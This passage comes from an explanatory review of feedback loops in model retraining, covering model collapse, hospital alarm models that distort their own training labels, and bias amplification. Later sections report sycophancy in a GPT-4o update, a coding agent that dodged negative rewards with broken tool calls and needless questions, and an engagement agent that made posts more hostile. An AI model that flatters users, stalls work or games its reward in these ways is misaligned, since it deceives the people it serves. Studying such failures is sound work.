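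But a base model has been trained on many refund policies from the web, where 30 days is a common period. If it answers "30 days" 60% of the time, restarting pulls the assistant's rate towards 60%. Even with perfectly clean tickets, 12% of the answers would be wrong after every restart, whereas continuing would reduce the error to 10%, then 2%, because it preserves corrections as well as mistakes.

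Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a proof by Bertrand and others that continuing to train the same model can prevent collapse if the first model is good enough and the share of human data stays above a minimum. As far as they knew, no leading laboratory had built its main models this way. The experiments with OPT-125m and TinyStories didn't compare the two methods, so they don't settle which is safer.

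### Is one human data point enough?

Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported in 2026 that a single human-made data point could prevent collapse. The claim comes from Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi's *Lost in Retraining* (2025). Their proof covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes those for coin flips and dice rolls, and they point out that large neural networks work under very different conditions.

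In each round, the model trains on *M* samples of its own and *m* from outside. Without outside samples, it ends up stuck on a few outcomes. One outside sample per round can prevent this however large *M* is, because a larger *M* weakens the random drift as much as it dilutes the outside sample. In the long run, the probability of finding the model at the setting θ is proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D(q,\theta)}$$

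where *D* measures the mismatch between the outside distribution *q* and the model. *M* does not appear.

Preventing collapse does not necessarily keep a model accurate. For a fair coin, the formula implies that with one outside toss per round, the model's probability of heads wanders between 0 and 100% and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Keeping it typically within 5 points of 50% takes 50 outside tosses per round. The hearing-aid topic, which makes up 0.2% of the outside data, would be practically absent most of the time if only one outside conversation arrived each month.

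*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that models need more human data than earlier work implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that diffusion models, which are common in image generation, stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. That doesn't establish the smallest safe share of fresh data, which probably differs between tasks.

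### Models that learn from each other

Human data can also fail to protect a model if its other sources are unstable. A source is stable if it is human data or a model that never changes. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) prove in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that, for linear regression and a broader class of statistical methods, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source, even indirectly. By collapse they mean that its error grows without bound relative to training on the same amount of real data.

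Suppose three models train only on each other, and a fourth trains on human data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if most of the fourth model's data is human. If one of the three also receives a steady share of human data, none of them collapses, because that data reaches the others indirectly. A model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing, provided the model that wrote the text has a steady supply of human data.

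The result concerns the long run and assumes that the datasets don't grow too fast. Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a frozen model that always answers "30 days" would pass on the same mistake forever.

### What a verifier has to know

A developer can also check synthetic data before training on it. Whether this helps depends on how often right and wrong answers pass the check:

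$$\text{odds of a wrong answer after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of wrong answers that pass}}{\text{share of right answers that pass}}$$

If a tenth of the refund answers are wrong and each new model copies the proportions in its data, three filters give these results:

| Filter | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Wrong after one round | Wrong after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
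| Compares with the refund policy | 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Cannot tell right from wrong | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Compares with the false help article | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

A verifier therefore helps only with errors that it catches and the generator doesn't. Even a verifier with high average accuracy can miss the generator's errors. If a second model is accurate on history and arithmetic but makes the same mistake about refunds as the assistant, it will remove the history and arithmetic errors and leave the refund error in place.

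In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger outside model to check and standardise the answers. Each round restarted from the same base model and trained on all the data so far. Even with verified answers, ordinary synthetic data made Llama 3 better at some kinds of maths problem it already handled well, such as money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. A model tends to write the kinds of problems it can already solve, and checking the answers doesn't change which problems it writes.

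Their remedy is to find the model's weak skills, generate problems that require them, and keep the problems on which the model's answers moderately disagree. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model averaged 72.9% on four reasoning tests, up from 71.1%. It averaged 71.5% when trained with a standard method of generating problems and 71.9% when trained on human data. The gains are small and depend on a verifier with more knowledge than the model.

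During training, *ForTIFAI* (2025) skips tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), this lets a model tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before it collapses. The method may preserve variety, but it can't correct a confident mistake, because it skips confident answers whether they are right or wrong.

### Wikipedia in small languages

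In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on a loop of this kind outside the laboratory, in which machine-translated Wikipedia articles in small languages end up in training data. Someone publishes a faulty translation, a developer collects it as an example of the language, and the next model learns the faults.

Unlike English, small languages have little human text to dilute the errors and few speakers to check the articles. A translation model also tends to make the same mistake in many articles, so the errors are likely to be systematic, and keeping the older human text would only slow their growth. The case shows that errors can get back into training data this way, but measuring collapse would require testing successive models on translations by fluent speakers. Live Science reported that no deployed AI system had yet collapsed.

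### The monthly update

The headphone company fine-tunes on the latest month's tickets, so each month's data replaces the last, and "30 days" is a systematic error. If it instead kept 1,000 tickets that people answered before the company introduced the assistant, and each month added 1,000 that the assistant answered, the human share would be 50% after one month but only 8% after a year. The old tickets can also become wrong if the company changes its refund period.

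The loop is only partly closed, because customers still write the questions. Unlike in the practice conversations, the hearing-aid problem comes back whenever a customer has it, but the assistant can lose the ability to answer it correctly.

Checking refund answers against the official policy would help more than any change to the data mixture. If half the answers were wrong, the first filter in the table would reduce the share of wrong answers to 10% in one month and 1.2% in two. For hearing aids, the company may have no written policy to check against, so it needs employees to answer some of those tickets without seeing the assistant's reply.

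## Retraining on outcomes and ratings that the model has influenced

The headphone company can check a refund answer against its policy because the assistant had no part in writing the policy. The company has no independent standard for checking the label "resolved", which the assistant influences. Even if the company removed all the assistant's text from the training data, the assistant would still influence the next model through those labels.

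Hospitals provide a clear example of this loop. A typical model uses blood tests and vital signs to estimate how likely a patient is to die or get worse, and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a set threshold. Staff respond to the alarm, the patient's outcome goes into the health record, and the hospital later retrains the model on that record.

### How an alarm changes the record

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 intensive-care patients, 100 would die under usual care. A model raises an alarm for 70 of those 100 and, wrongly, for 180 of the other 900. A false alarm may lead doctors to give a patient who would have lived palliative care, which relieves pain but doesn't fight the disease. If the patient then dies, the alarm looks correct in the record. A correct alarm may lead to early treatment that saves the patient, and the alarm then looks false in the record. The table shows each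 effect separately.

| | Alarms change nothing | A tenth of false alarms come true | A tenth of correct alarms prevent the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 100 | 118 | 93 |
| Alarms followed by death | 70 of 250 (28%) | 88 of 250 (35%) | 63 of 250 (25%) |
| Deaths preceded by an alarm | 70% | 75% | 68% |

The model looks more accurate where it contributed to 18 deaths and less accurate where it helped prevent seven. If the alarms caused seven deaths and prevented seven others, every figure would match those in the first column, even though 14 patients' records would be different.

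A hospital that judges its model by these figures can therefore keep a harmful model or abandon a good one. van Amsterdam et al. (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can predict outcomes well after deployment and still harm patients. In simulations for *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, effective treatment lowered a model's measured accuracy even though its real ability to predict had not changed. The problem can affect even a hospital's first machine-learning model. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, use data from King's College Hospital in London to show that existing early warning systems already distort the records on which researchers evaluate new models.

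### False alarms that come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the palliative-care case with the records of about 31,270 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, roughly a tenth of which ended in death. They trained models to predict death and applied them to new patients. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death, they changed that patient's label from "survived" to "died", then retrained on the altered data and repeated the procedure. They didn't change the labels of patients whom a model wrongly predicted would survive, because such patients get treatment anyway.

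The researchers tested logistic regression, a simple statistical model, over 50 updates. After each update, they reset the alarm threshold to bring the false positive rate, the share of survivors for whom the model raises an alarm, back to 20%. But the data they used to set the threshold counted earlier false alarms as deaths, so the true rate kept rising from its initial 20%. They measured this rate on separate records with the true outcomes.

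AUC, the usual measure of such models, hardly changed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If retraining raises everyone's score without changing their order, more patients cross the alarm threshold but the AUC stays the same.

With a random forest, a more flexible type of model, AUC fell too. A forest trained on the first two years of data and never updated did better than one updated through the feedback loop, but much worse than one updated on true outcomes. Refitting a model on only the past year's data was among the worst ways to update it, although earlier research had recommended this method for the same hospital because it helped models adapt to a new record system.

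These results assume that doctors follow every alarm and that every patient they then stop treating dies. When the simulated doctors ignored some alarms, the false positive rate rose more slowly. Adam and colleagues propose testing for the loop by checking whether the share of deaths preceded by an alarm rises after deployment, as it does from 70% to 75% in the table. For a model trained on 1,000 patients with a false positive rate of 10%, the test needed 60 new records, and the rate had not yet risen by then. For a model trained on 100 patients, it needed 40, but the rate had already reached 26.5%. The test can detect only false alarms that lead to deaths, because the share falls when alarms prevent deaths or the model is just getting worse.

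### Why the false labels are hard to find

In this simulation, all 180 false alarms are recorded as deaths alongside 100 real ones, so 64% of the recorded deaths are false. A hospital that wanted to remove the false labels before retraining would have to identify that many.

They are also hard to recognise. A clerk's typing errors affect all kinds of patients, so a mislabelled patient tends to stand out among similar patients with correct labels. But the model's false alarms affect patients who resemble those who died, and the loop mislabels them all in the same direction.

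Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, tested three ways of finding false labels on datasets about income and credit risk, comparing random errors with errors from the feedback loop. Leave-one-out removes each example in turn and checks whether the model improves. Data Shapley estimates each example's average effect across many subsets of the data. The simplest method picks the alarms the model was least confident about. On the income data, all three found random errors more often than chance but had more trouble with the loop's errors. On the credit data, none found the loop's errors more often than chance.

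Two other methods helped somewhat on the intensive-care data. One gives less weight to training examples that conflict with a small set of clean ones, and the other corrects the model's probabilities for its known false positive rate. Dropping every new patient for whom the model had raised an alarm from the training data worked best, though it was the crudest method. Adam and colleagues warn that without such measures, repeated updates eventually make the model predict its own outputs.

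The alarm threshold and the type of model chosen before deployment also mattered. Developers often pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deaths that the model predicts. On the intensive-care data, that threshold gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 score gave 9% and led to a better model in the long run. When the false positive rate started at 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false labels more closely. The neural network had eventually performed better than logistic regression when the labels were correct.

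Frequent updates did no measurable extra harm when the team kept all the old data in the training set, but they did considerable harm when the team dropped old data. Keeping old data also limited the damage when models were retrained on generated text.

One result favours human review. The team compared two models that began with about the same number of false labels. One had a false positive rate of 20%, but reviewers corrected half of these errors before they entered the record. The other had a rate of 10% and no corrections. The first model deteriorated less because its corrections covered errors of every kind, whereas a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones.

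### Scores that predict their own effect

Adam and colleagues' definition of error amplification excludes correct alarms that prevent the event. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse that case mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They compare it to flu vaccination. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, the next year's data show little flu, and a model trained on those data predicts so little risk that nobody seems to need the vaccine.

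Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of emergency admission if nobody intervenes, and each point of predicted risk leads doctors to take measures that lower the real risk by half a point. The model predicts 60%, and the doctors bring the risk down to 30%. The hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, it predicts 30%, the doctors do less, and the risk rises to 45%. After further rounds the prediction settles at 40%:

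$$r = 60 - 0.5\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 40$$

The prediction is now correct, but only for patients whose doctors react to a score of 40%. If the hospital switched the score off because 40% seemed tolerable, the risk would return to 60%. The bank's loan model also influenced the outcome it predicted, but it increased defaults, whereas this score reduces the risk.

If each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the real risk by one point, the prediction alternates between 60% and 0%, and the hospital treats these patients in one period and neglects them in the next. Liley and colleagues prove that the prediction keeps alternating between two values whenever the doctors' response is at least this strong, assuming each model trains only on the latest period. If the hospital trained on all periods together, the second model would predict 30%, the average of 60% and 0%, and the real risk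 would also be 30%. The alternation would stop, but the prediction would still be only half the risk without treatment.

They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse results once doctors act on the scores, so a hospital may reject a real improvement. They discuss three kinds of solution: modelling the interventions explicitly, controlling them, and keeping a small group of patients whose care the score doesn't influence.

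### From simulated hospitals to a real one

How quickly prevented deaths damage a model depends on how often alarms prevent them. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) define the effective intervention rate as the share of correct alarms that doctors act on and that prevent the outcome. They simulated rates from 0 to 75% using data on 130,000 patients from one hospital system in New York and one in Boston.

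With a rate of only 5%, a single retraining lowered the AUC of a model that predicts death from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold always set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors who got a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%. Most of the damage came in the first one or two retrainings. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports that, in the version published in 2023, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors without an alarm) after one retraining.

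Prevented deaths probably don't account for all of the lost specificity. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly predicted would survive. If a tenth of patients die, that adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, almost as many as the four or five that the alarms prevent. The added deaths are among patients who looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to raise many more alarms to find them. Raising the intervention rate tenfold, to 50%, increased the average loss of specificity only from 20% to 31%, which also suggests another cause. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining did damage even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

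A deployed model can also contaminate the labels used to train a different model, even if the team building the new model has never deployed one. In another simulation, the hospital first used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and researchers later developed a model that predicts death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When using the kidney model prevented half of the outcomes it correctly predicted, 185 of those 404 deaths were no longer in the data. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

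St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has real data on how often alerts change outcomes. Since October 2020, it has used CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying the clinicians and reviewing the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They acted more often when they agreed. An alert that a doctor expects or rejects probably changes little about the patient's care, which limits contamination of the retraining data.

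The effective intervention rate at St. Michael's was closest to 10%. When Colacci and colleagues simulated retraining with the observed rates, contamination lowered the AUC by less than 2% each time. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger drop, nearly 10%, with a lower intervention rate. However, the patients, predicted outcome and alarm settings differed between the studies, and the larger figure includes neglect. The losses at St. Michael's would still add up over repeated retraining. At 1% each time, ten retrainings would take a model from an AUC of 0.80 to 0.72. A slow decline therefore seems plausible there and a sudden collapse unlikely, though the estimate rests on 100 alerts at one hospital and the retraining was simulated.

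### Which patients to leave out

To limit the decline, Colacci and colleagues removed every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, because the alert might have prevented one. They conclude that this may help. However, removing these patients also selects patients by their outcome, which can introduce a new bias.

The last column of the table shows how. Of the 250 patients with an alarm, 63 died and 187 survived. Seven of the survivors would have died without the alarm, and the other 180 alarms were false. Dropping all the survivors removes the seven misleading records, but also the 180 from which the model would have learned which alarms were false. In the remaining data, every patient with an alarm dies, although their true risk is 28%. The next model may overestimate their risk, and AUC may not reveal the error because it depends only on the order of the scores.

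Dropping every patient with an alarm, as in Adam and colleagues' best method, avoids this distortion. But the 750 remaining patients include only 30 deaths, all of which the model missed. The next model then has to learn what a typical high-risk patient looks like from data that predate the first model, and those data become outdated.

Removing only the patients whose care changed because of an alarm would be better, but the hospital then has to record which alarms its doctors acted on. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start doing so immediately, because otherwise every patient with an alarm may become unsuitable for training. They also tried giving the model data on which patients had received an intervention, but it relied too heavily on that data and did worse on new patients. Neither this nor removing patients fully restored performance.

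### Changes that a loop didn't cause

Never updating the model would avoid contamination, but it can make predictions less accurate. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) tested update strategies for a model that predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model's average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.62 without updates, and 0.64 or 0.65 with retraining on all past data. Retraining on only the latest batch did little better than not updating.

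The labels came from glucose sensors, and the experiment didn't simulate patients or doctors reacting to predictions, so it shows how much retraining changes a model without a feedback loop. Between one update and the next, up to 7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk. Flips were more common for older children, girls, and children from families with less income or education, and these differences didn't always show up in average accuracy. A hospital that sees a few per cent of predictions flip after an update can't conclude from that alone that its model has contaminated the labels.

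Bilionis and colleagues also write that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their figures support this for age and education, where the gaps were wider than after retraining on all the data, but not for sex, where they were smaller.

### Thumbs up as a label

A chatbot's training data may contain only a user's thumbs up, rather than an outcome as definite as death or survival. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

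OpenAI's update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training uses to decide which answers to make more likely (Willison, 2025, quoting the company). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explains that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

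A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and a flattering one gets 0.5. Three new signals each give the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If a developer adds one or two of them, each with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, so testing each new signal on its own would not reveal a problem. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68.

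OpenAI's checks before the release failed for different reasons. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who get the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and the good A/B results persuaded the company to go ahead, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website.

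The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because, like the new reward, they mostly measured whether users liked the answers. No method for finding false labels would have removed the users' ratings, because the users really were pleased.

It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The episode covers only one pass through the feedback loop, because OpenAI restored the old model before it could train another on ratings of the flattering one.

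### A new model every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, goes through the same cycle about every five hours to update Composer, an agent that edits users' code. Each time, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, trains on them and releases a new version. The company prefers real users to simulated ones because a simulation of a user is never quite accurate.

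Training Composer on real users' reactions brought modest gains. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) reports that the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls, which are commands that fail to run, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

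Both tricks can raise an agent's score because users can reject only the edits it makes. Suppose a kept edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1, and no edit earns 0. The agent then does better by making no edit whenever the user would probably reject it. Now suppose users keep 90% of edits on 60 easy tasks and 30% on 40 hard ones. An agent that attempts all 100 tasks gets 66 edits kept. An agent that skips the hard ones gets 54 of 60 kept, which raises its success rate from 66% to 90% even though it finishes 12 fewer tasks.

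These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Cursor's gains came about this way. But the example shows why a company can't judge such a loop by the outcomes of completed work alone. The headphone company has the same problem with its closed tickets. If its assistant asks for the order number, then a photo, then the serial number, some customers will give up, and their tickets will close as resolved.

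## How loops amplify social bias and toxic language

Some customers are probably more likely than others to give up when the assistant asks for another serial number. Those who write in broken English may drop out more often because they find the extra questions hardest to answer.

Suppose these customers send 5% of the company's tickets. After a few monthly updates, the assistant's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on their tickets and rises from 90% to 92% on everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is then 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 92 = 90.4%, up from 90%.

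### How a loop singles out a group

A small group supplies few training examples, so its unusual cases disappear by chance sooner. It also makes up a small share of any test. If the company checks 1,000 tickets a month, about 50 come from these customers, and the sampling error in the accuracy measured on those 50 is at least four percentage points.

Ambiguous messages also put people outside the majority at a disadvantage, because the most probable reading is usually the one that fits the majority, as with the women whom the classifier tagged as nurses. If a short message in broken English could be asking for either a refund or a repair, the assistant assumes the customer wants whatever most customers want.

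A filter's errors can compound when models are repeatedly retrained on filtered output. Suppose a toxicity filter wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary messages and 20% of harmless messages in a dialect it handles badly. Each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of dialect to ordinary messages in the training data by 0.80/0.95. If retraining is monthly and each model generates the next batch in the proportions it learned, the dialect's share falls from 10% to 8.6% after one month and to 1.4% after a year.

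Wang, Cai and colleagues point out in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* that a group the model serves badly sends fewer queries, so developers collect less data from it. The next model then has even less data from that group to learn from, even when all the labels are correct and nothing has been filtered out.

### From 70% women to 97%

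Taori and Hashimoto ran three experiments to test their theorem on how bias grows. In one, which used dog pictures made by an image generator, the bias grew by less than a percentage point over 90 rounds. The pattern was the same with a collection that wasn't synthetic.

The second experiment used imSitu, a collection of photos labeled with the activity and the people and objects involved. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities, such as cooking, in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. They started with 20,000 photos, added 5,000 a round, and retrained the model from scratch each time.

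Women made up about 70% of the people in these photos, but the first model, trained only on human labels, labelled 90% of them as women. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 95% when the model labelled half of the new photos and 97% when it labelled 80%. Most of the distortion therefore came from ordinary training, and the loop added five to seven points. The theorem set no useful limit here because δ was already 20 points. Even with equal numbers of human and model labels, its upper bound was 70 + 40 = 110%.

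The models also exaggerated in the other direction. For activities with 20% to 40% women, the share fell below 10%. These errors can cancel out in an average. With equal numbers of photos from activities with 70% and 30% women, the overall share of women would go from 50% to at most 54%, so the model would look nearly balanced.

### A group that disappears

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied chains of classifiers, each trained on its predecessor's labels for generated pictures. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On one set, the gaps between the two colour groups widened by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the team scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones, accuracy was close to 100% and the groups seemed to get almost equal treatment. A company that uses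 its previous model to check the next one could be misled in the same way.

In a harsher setting, each image generator also trained on the previous generator's output. In the test with celebrity photos, the smaller gender group fell to 0% of the generated images within ten generations.

As the generated pictures looked less and less like digits, classifiers that learned from their predecessors' labels unexpectedly became 10 to 20 points more accurate than those that kept learning from the original labeller, because each could adapt to the generator's changing output. They were also considerably less fair, by 0.6 on one set of digits, so a developer who compared the two methods only by accuracy would choose the less fair one.

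All these chains ran without fresh human data. When half of each batch came from the original data, the decline was much slower.

### Toxic text and the most probable text

Taori and Hashimoto's third experiment used sentences from the web with varying levels of toxicity. They split each sentence in two and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to complete the first half. In each of 13 rounds, the model wrote 4,000 of the 5,000 new examples. They counted toxic completions with an automatic classifier and used quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition, because repetitive completions tended to contain many.

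| How the model wrote | Toxic completions, first to last model | Quotation marks per completion, first to last model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 14.5% to 14.5% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Beam search | 14.5% to 11.5% | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Beam search, overfitted model | Close to sampling | About 0.6 to 0.8 |

The paper's introduction lists toxicity among the things that grow in such a loop, but neither sampling nor ordinary beam search made the text more toxic. Completions written by people were toxic 23% of the time. The first models were already less toxic than that, and beam search widened the difference. In the theorem's terms this is a growing bias, because the output moves away from the human data, though most people would call it an improvement.

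Beam search was less stable because it exaggerates whatever is most common. At each step, it extends the ten most probable partial completions by one token and keeps the ten most probable results. Suppose a quotation mark has a 40% probability at some point and every other token has less than 10%. Sampling writes the quotation mark about 40% of the time, whereas beam search nearly always writes it, unless a later token changes the ranking. The next model then learns that a quotation mark nearly always belongs there.

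To stabilise beam search, Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted the model by training it for five times as many passes through the data. This made the model worse in one sense, but it also made the model memorise individual examples. An ordinary model tends to give similar prompts the same typical completion. The overfitted model's most probable completion depends instead on which example the prompt resembles, so across many prompts its completions vary roughly as the data do.

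The remedy made the model much worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity from 32 to 599. A quarter of the five-word sequences it generated also appeared in its training data, compared with 2% for sampling. The experiment is better evidence for the explanation than for the remedy, since a developer can simply use sampling.

### Political slant over ten generations

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model generate the same number of articles, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They used a classifier to measure the political slant of each article.

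Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. The share rose to 53.7% after training on a balanced set of human-written articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of training on generated articles. Centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning ones nearly disappeared. In an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, "undocumented immigrants" became "illegal immigrants" in the first generated version.

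These numbers probably overstate what would happen with sampling, because the models generated text deterministically. The later rounds are also hard to interpret. By the tenth, the article about Trump was mostly the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of leaning right.

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that bias amplification and model collapse have different causes. In their account, collapse can result from random sampling error alone. Bias grows systematically when the changes that reduce a model's training error also push its weights further toward an existing bias, which can happen however large the sample is.

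The researchers illustrate this with a simulation in which chance plays almost no part. They fitted a curve to 100,000 points centred on 0.5, but gave extra weight to points that an earlier model, centred on 0.6, rated as likely. Over ten rounds, the curve moved towards 0.6 and became narrower. Without the extra weight, it stayed where it was.

Their evidence from inside GPT-2 is weaker. They compared 66 fine-tuned versions and found that changes in the weights of 3,243 of 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in political slant, 1,033 with changes in text quality, and 389 with both. If the two sets were unrelated, about 363 neurons would be in both by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate mechanisms. But roughly 460 neurons would pass each test by chance, and a correlation doesn't show that a neuron causes the slant.

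Retaining 10% of the human articles in every round helped. The text remained coherent, and the right-leaning share was 41.9% after ten rounds. Keeping all earlier data gave a share of 42.7%. The first version of the paper concluded that both methods counter bias as well as collapse.

The team narrowed that conclusion after a second set-up, which started with only centrist articles and again kept 10% of them. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The team counts this as a failure to prevent bias amplification, but every human article in this set-up was centrist, so the model was moving closer to its human data. In both set-ups, keeping human articles pulled the model towards them, so whether this counts as less bias depends on which articles people supplied.

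### Nurses and attorneys in 2026

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a similar loop on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer but still very small model. They began with 27,752 biographies, split equally among 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model trained on biographies it had written, either by continuing the opening of a real one or by following three examples.

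After each round, the model had to choose which of two related professions fitted a real biography. The gap in the table is the typical difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies within a profession. It was 13.2 points after the first training on human text. That first model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question.

| Training data and starting point | Highest later gap | Gap at the end | MMLU at the end |
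|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Continued biographies, restarting from the base model | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Continued biographies, carrying on from the last model | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Biographies from examples, restarting | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Biographies from examples, carrying on | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In the third row, overall accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 77.4%. Over the same rounds, the model's disadvantage for male nurses, whom it could mistake for physicians, grew from 9 points to 43. For female attorneys, whom it could mistake for paralegals, it grew from 21 points to 49. Not every change followed a stereotype or lasted. The gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 to 12 in three consecutive rounds, so individual figures are noisy.

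Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap in the third row had already reached 15.8 points while MMLU had barely changed. The later rounds are weaker evidence, because MMLU also fell when the model trained only on human text. The smaller gap in the last row may reflect a general loss of ability rather than fairer treatment, since that model had dropped to the level of guessing on MMLU and its accuracy at choosing the right profession had fallen from 80.1% to 71.7%.

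### Copying and selecting

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found far less amplification. A process is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave open models of up to 32 billion parameters one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or cynicism about human nature, and then trained each generation on text from the previous one.

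When each round restarted from the original model, traits mostly stayed level or faded. In the trials with free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 cases, and even those cases were fragile. In a related test with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but almost vanished with 26. Where a trait did grow strongly, the text often became incoherent, in one case turning into rows of lucky emojis.

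This is compatible with the results on biographies. A threshold of 15 points would miss a six-point increase, and a trait that appears in all of a model's answers is different from a gap between two groups of people. Neither team tested a frontier model, so the size of these effects in the systems most people use remains uncertain.

In the preference experiment, the model learned from pairs of answers in which the latest model's answer was preferred and the original model's was rejected, simulating users who always prefer the newest version. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. Unlike plain copying, these pairs rewarded exaggeration because each one favoured slightly more of the trait.

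Audience feedback can also make a model's output more toxic without any training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter. The agent retrieves its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. This is an example of in-context reward hacking, in which an agent gets better at a measurable goal while causing a harmful side effect, using only what is in its prompt. According to the team's slides, neither different prompts nor larger models solved the problem.

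Small increases in hostility can add up. Suppose the agent writes two versions of each post, their hostility varies by about 5 points on a scale of 100, and the more hostile version always gets more replies. If the agent bases its next pair on that version, hostility rises by an average of 2.8 points a round, or 28 points in ten rounds, though no post is much worse than the one before. A test that starts from a fixed set of prompts would miss the increase because the agent isn't given its own successful posts. Pan and colleagues recommend evaluations that include the feedback.

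This also helps explain why toxicity rose here but not in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. Nobody in their loop rewarded toxic completions, whereas the Twitter agent's posts competed for attention and the controversial ones got more of it.

### Whose standard the loop keeps

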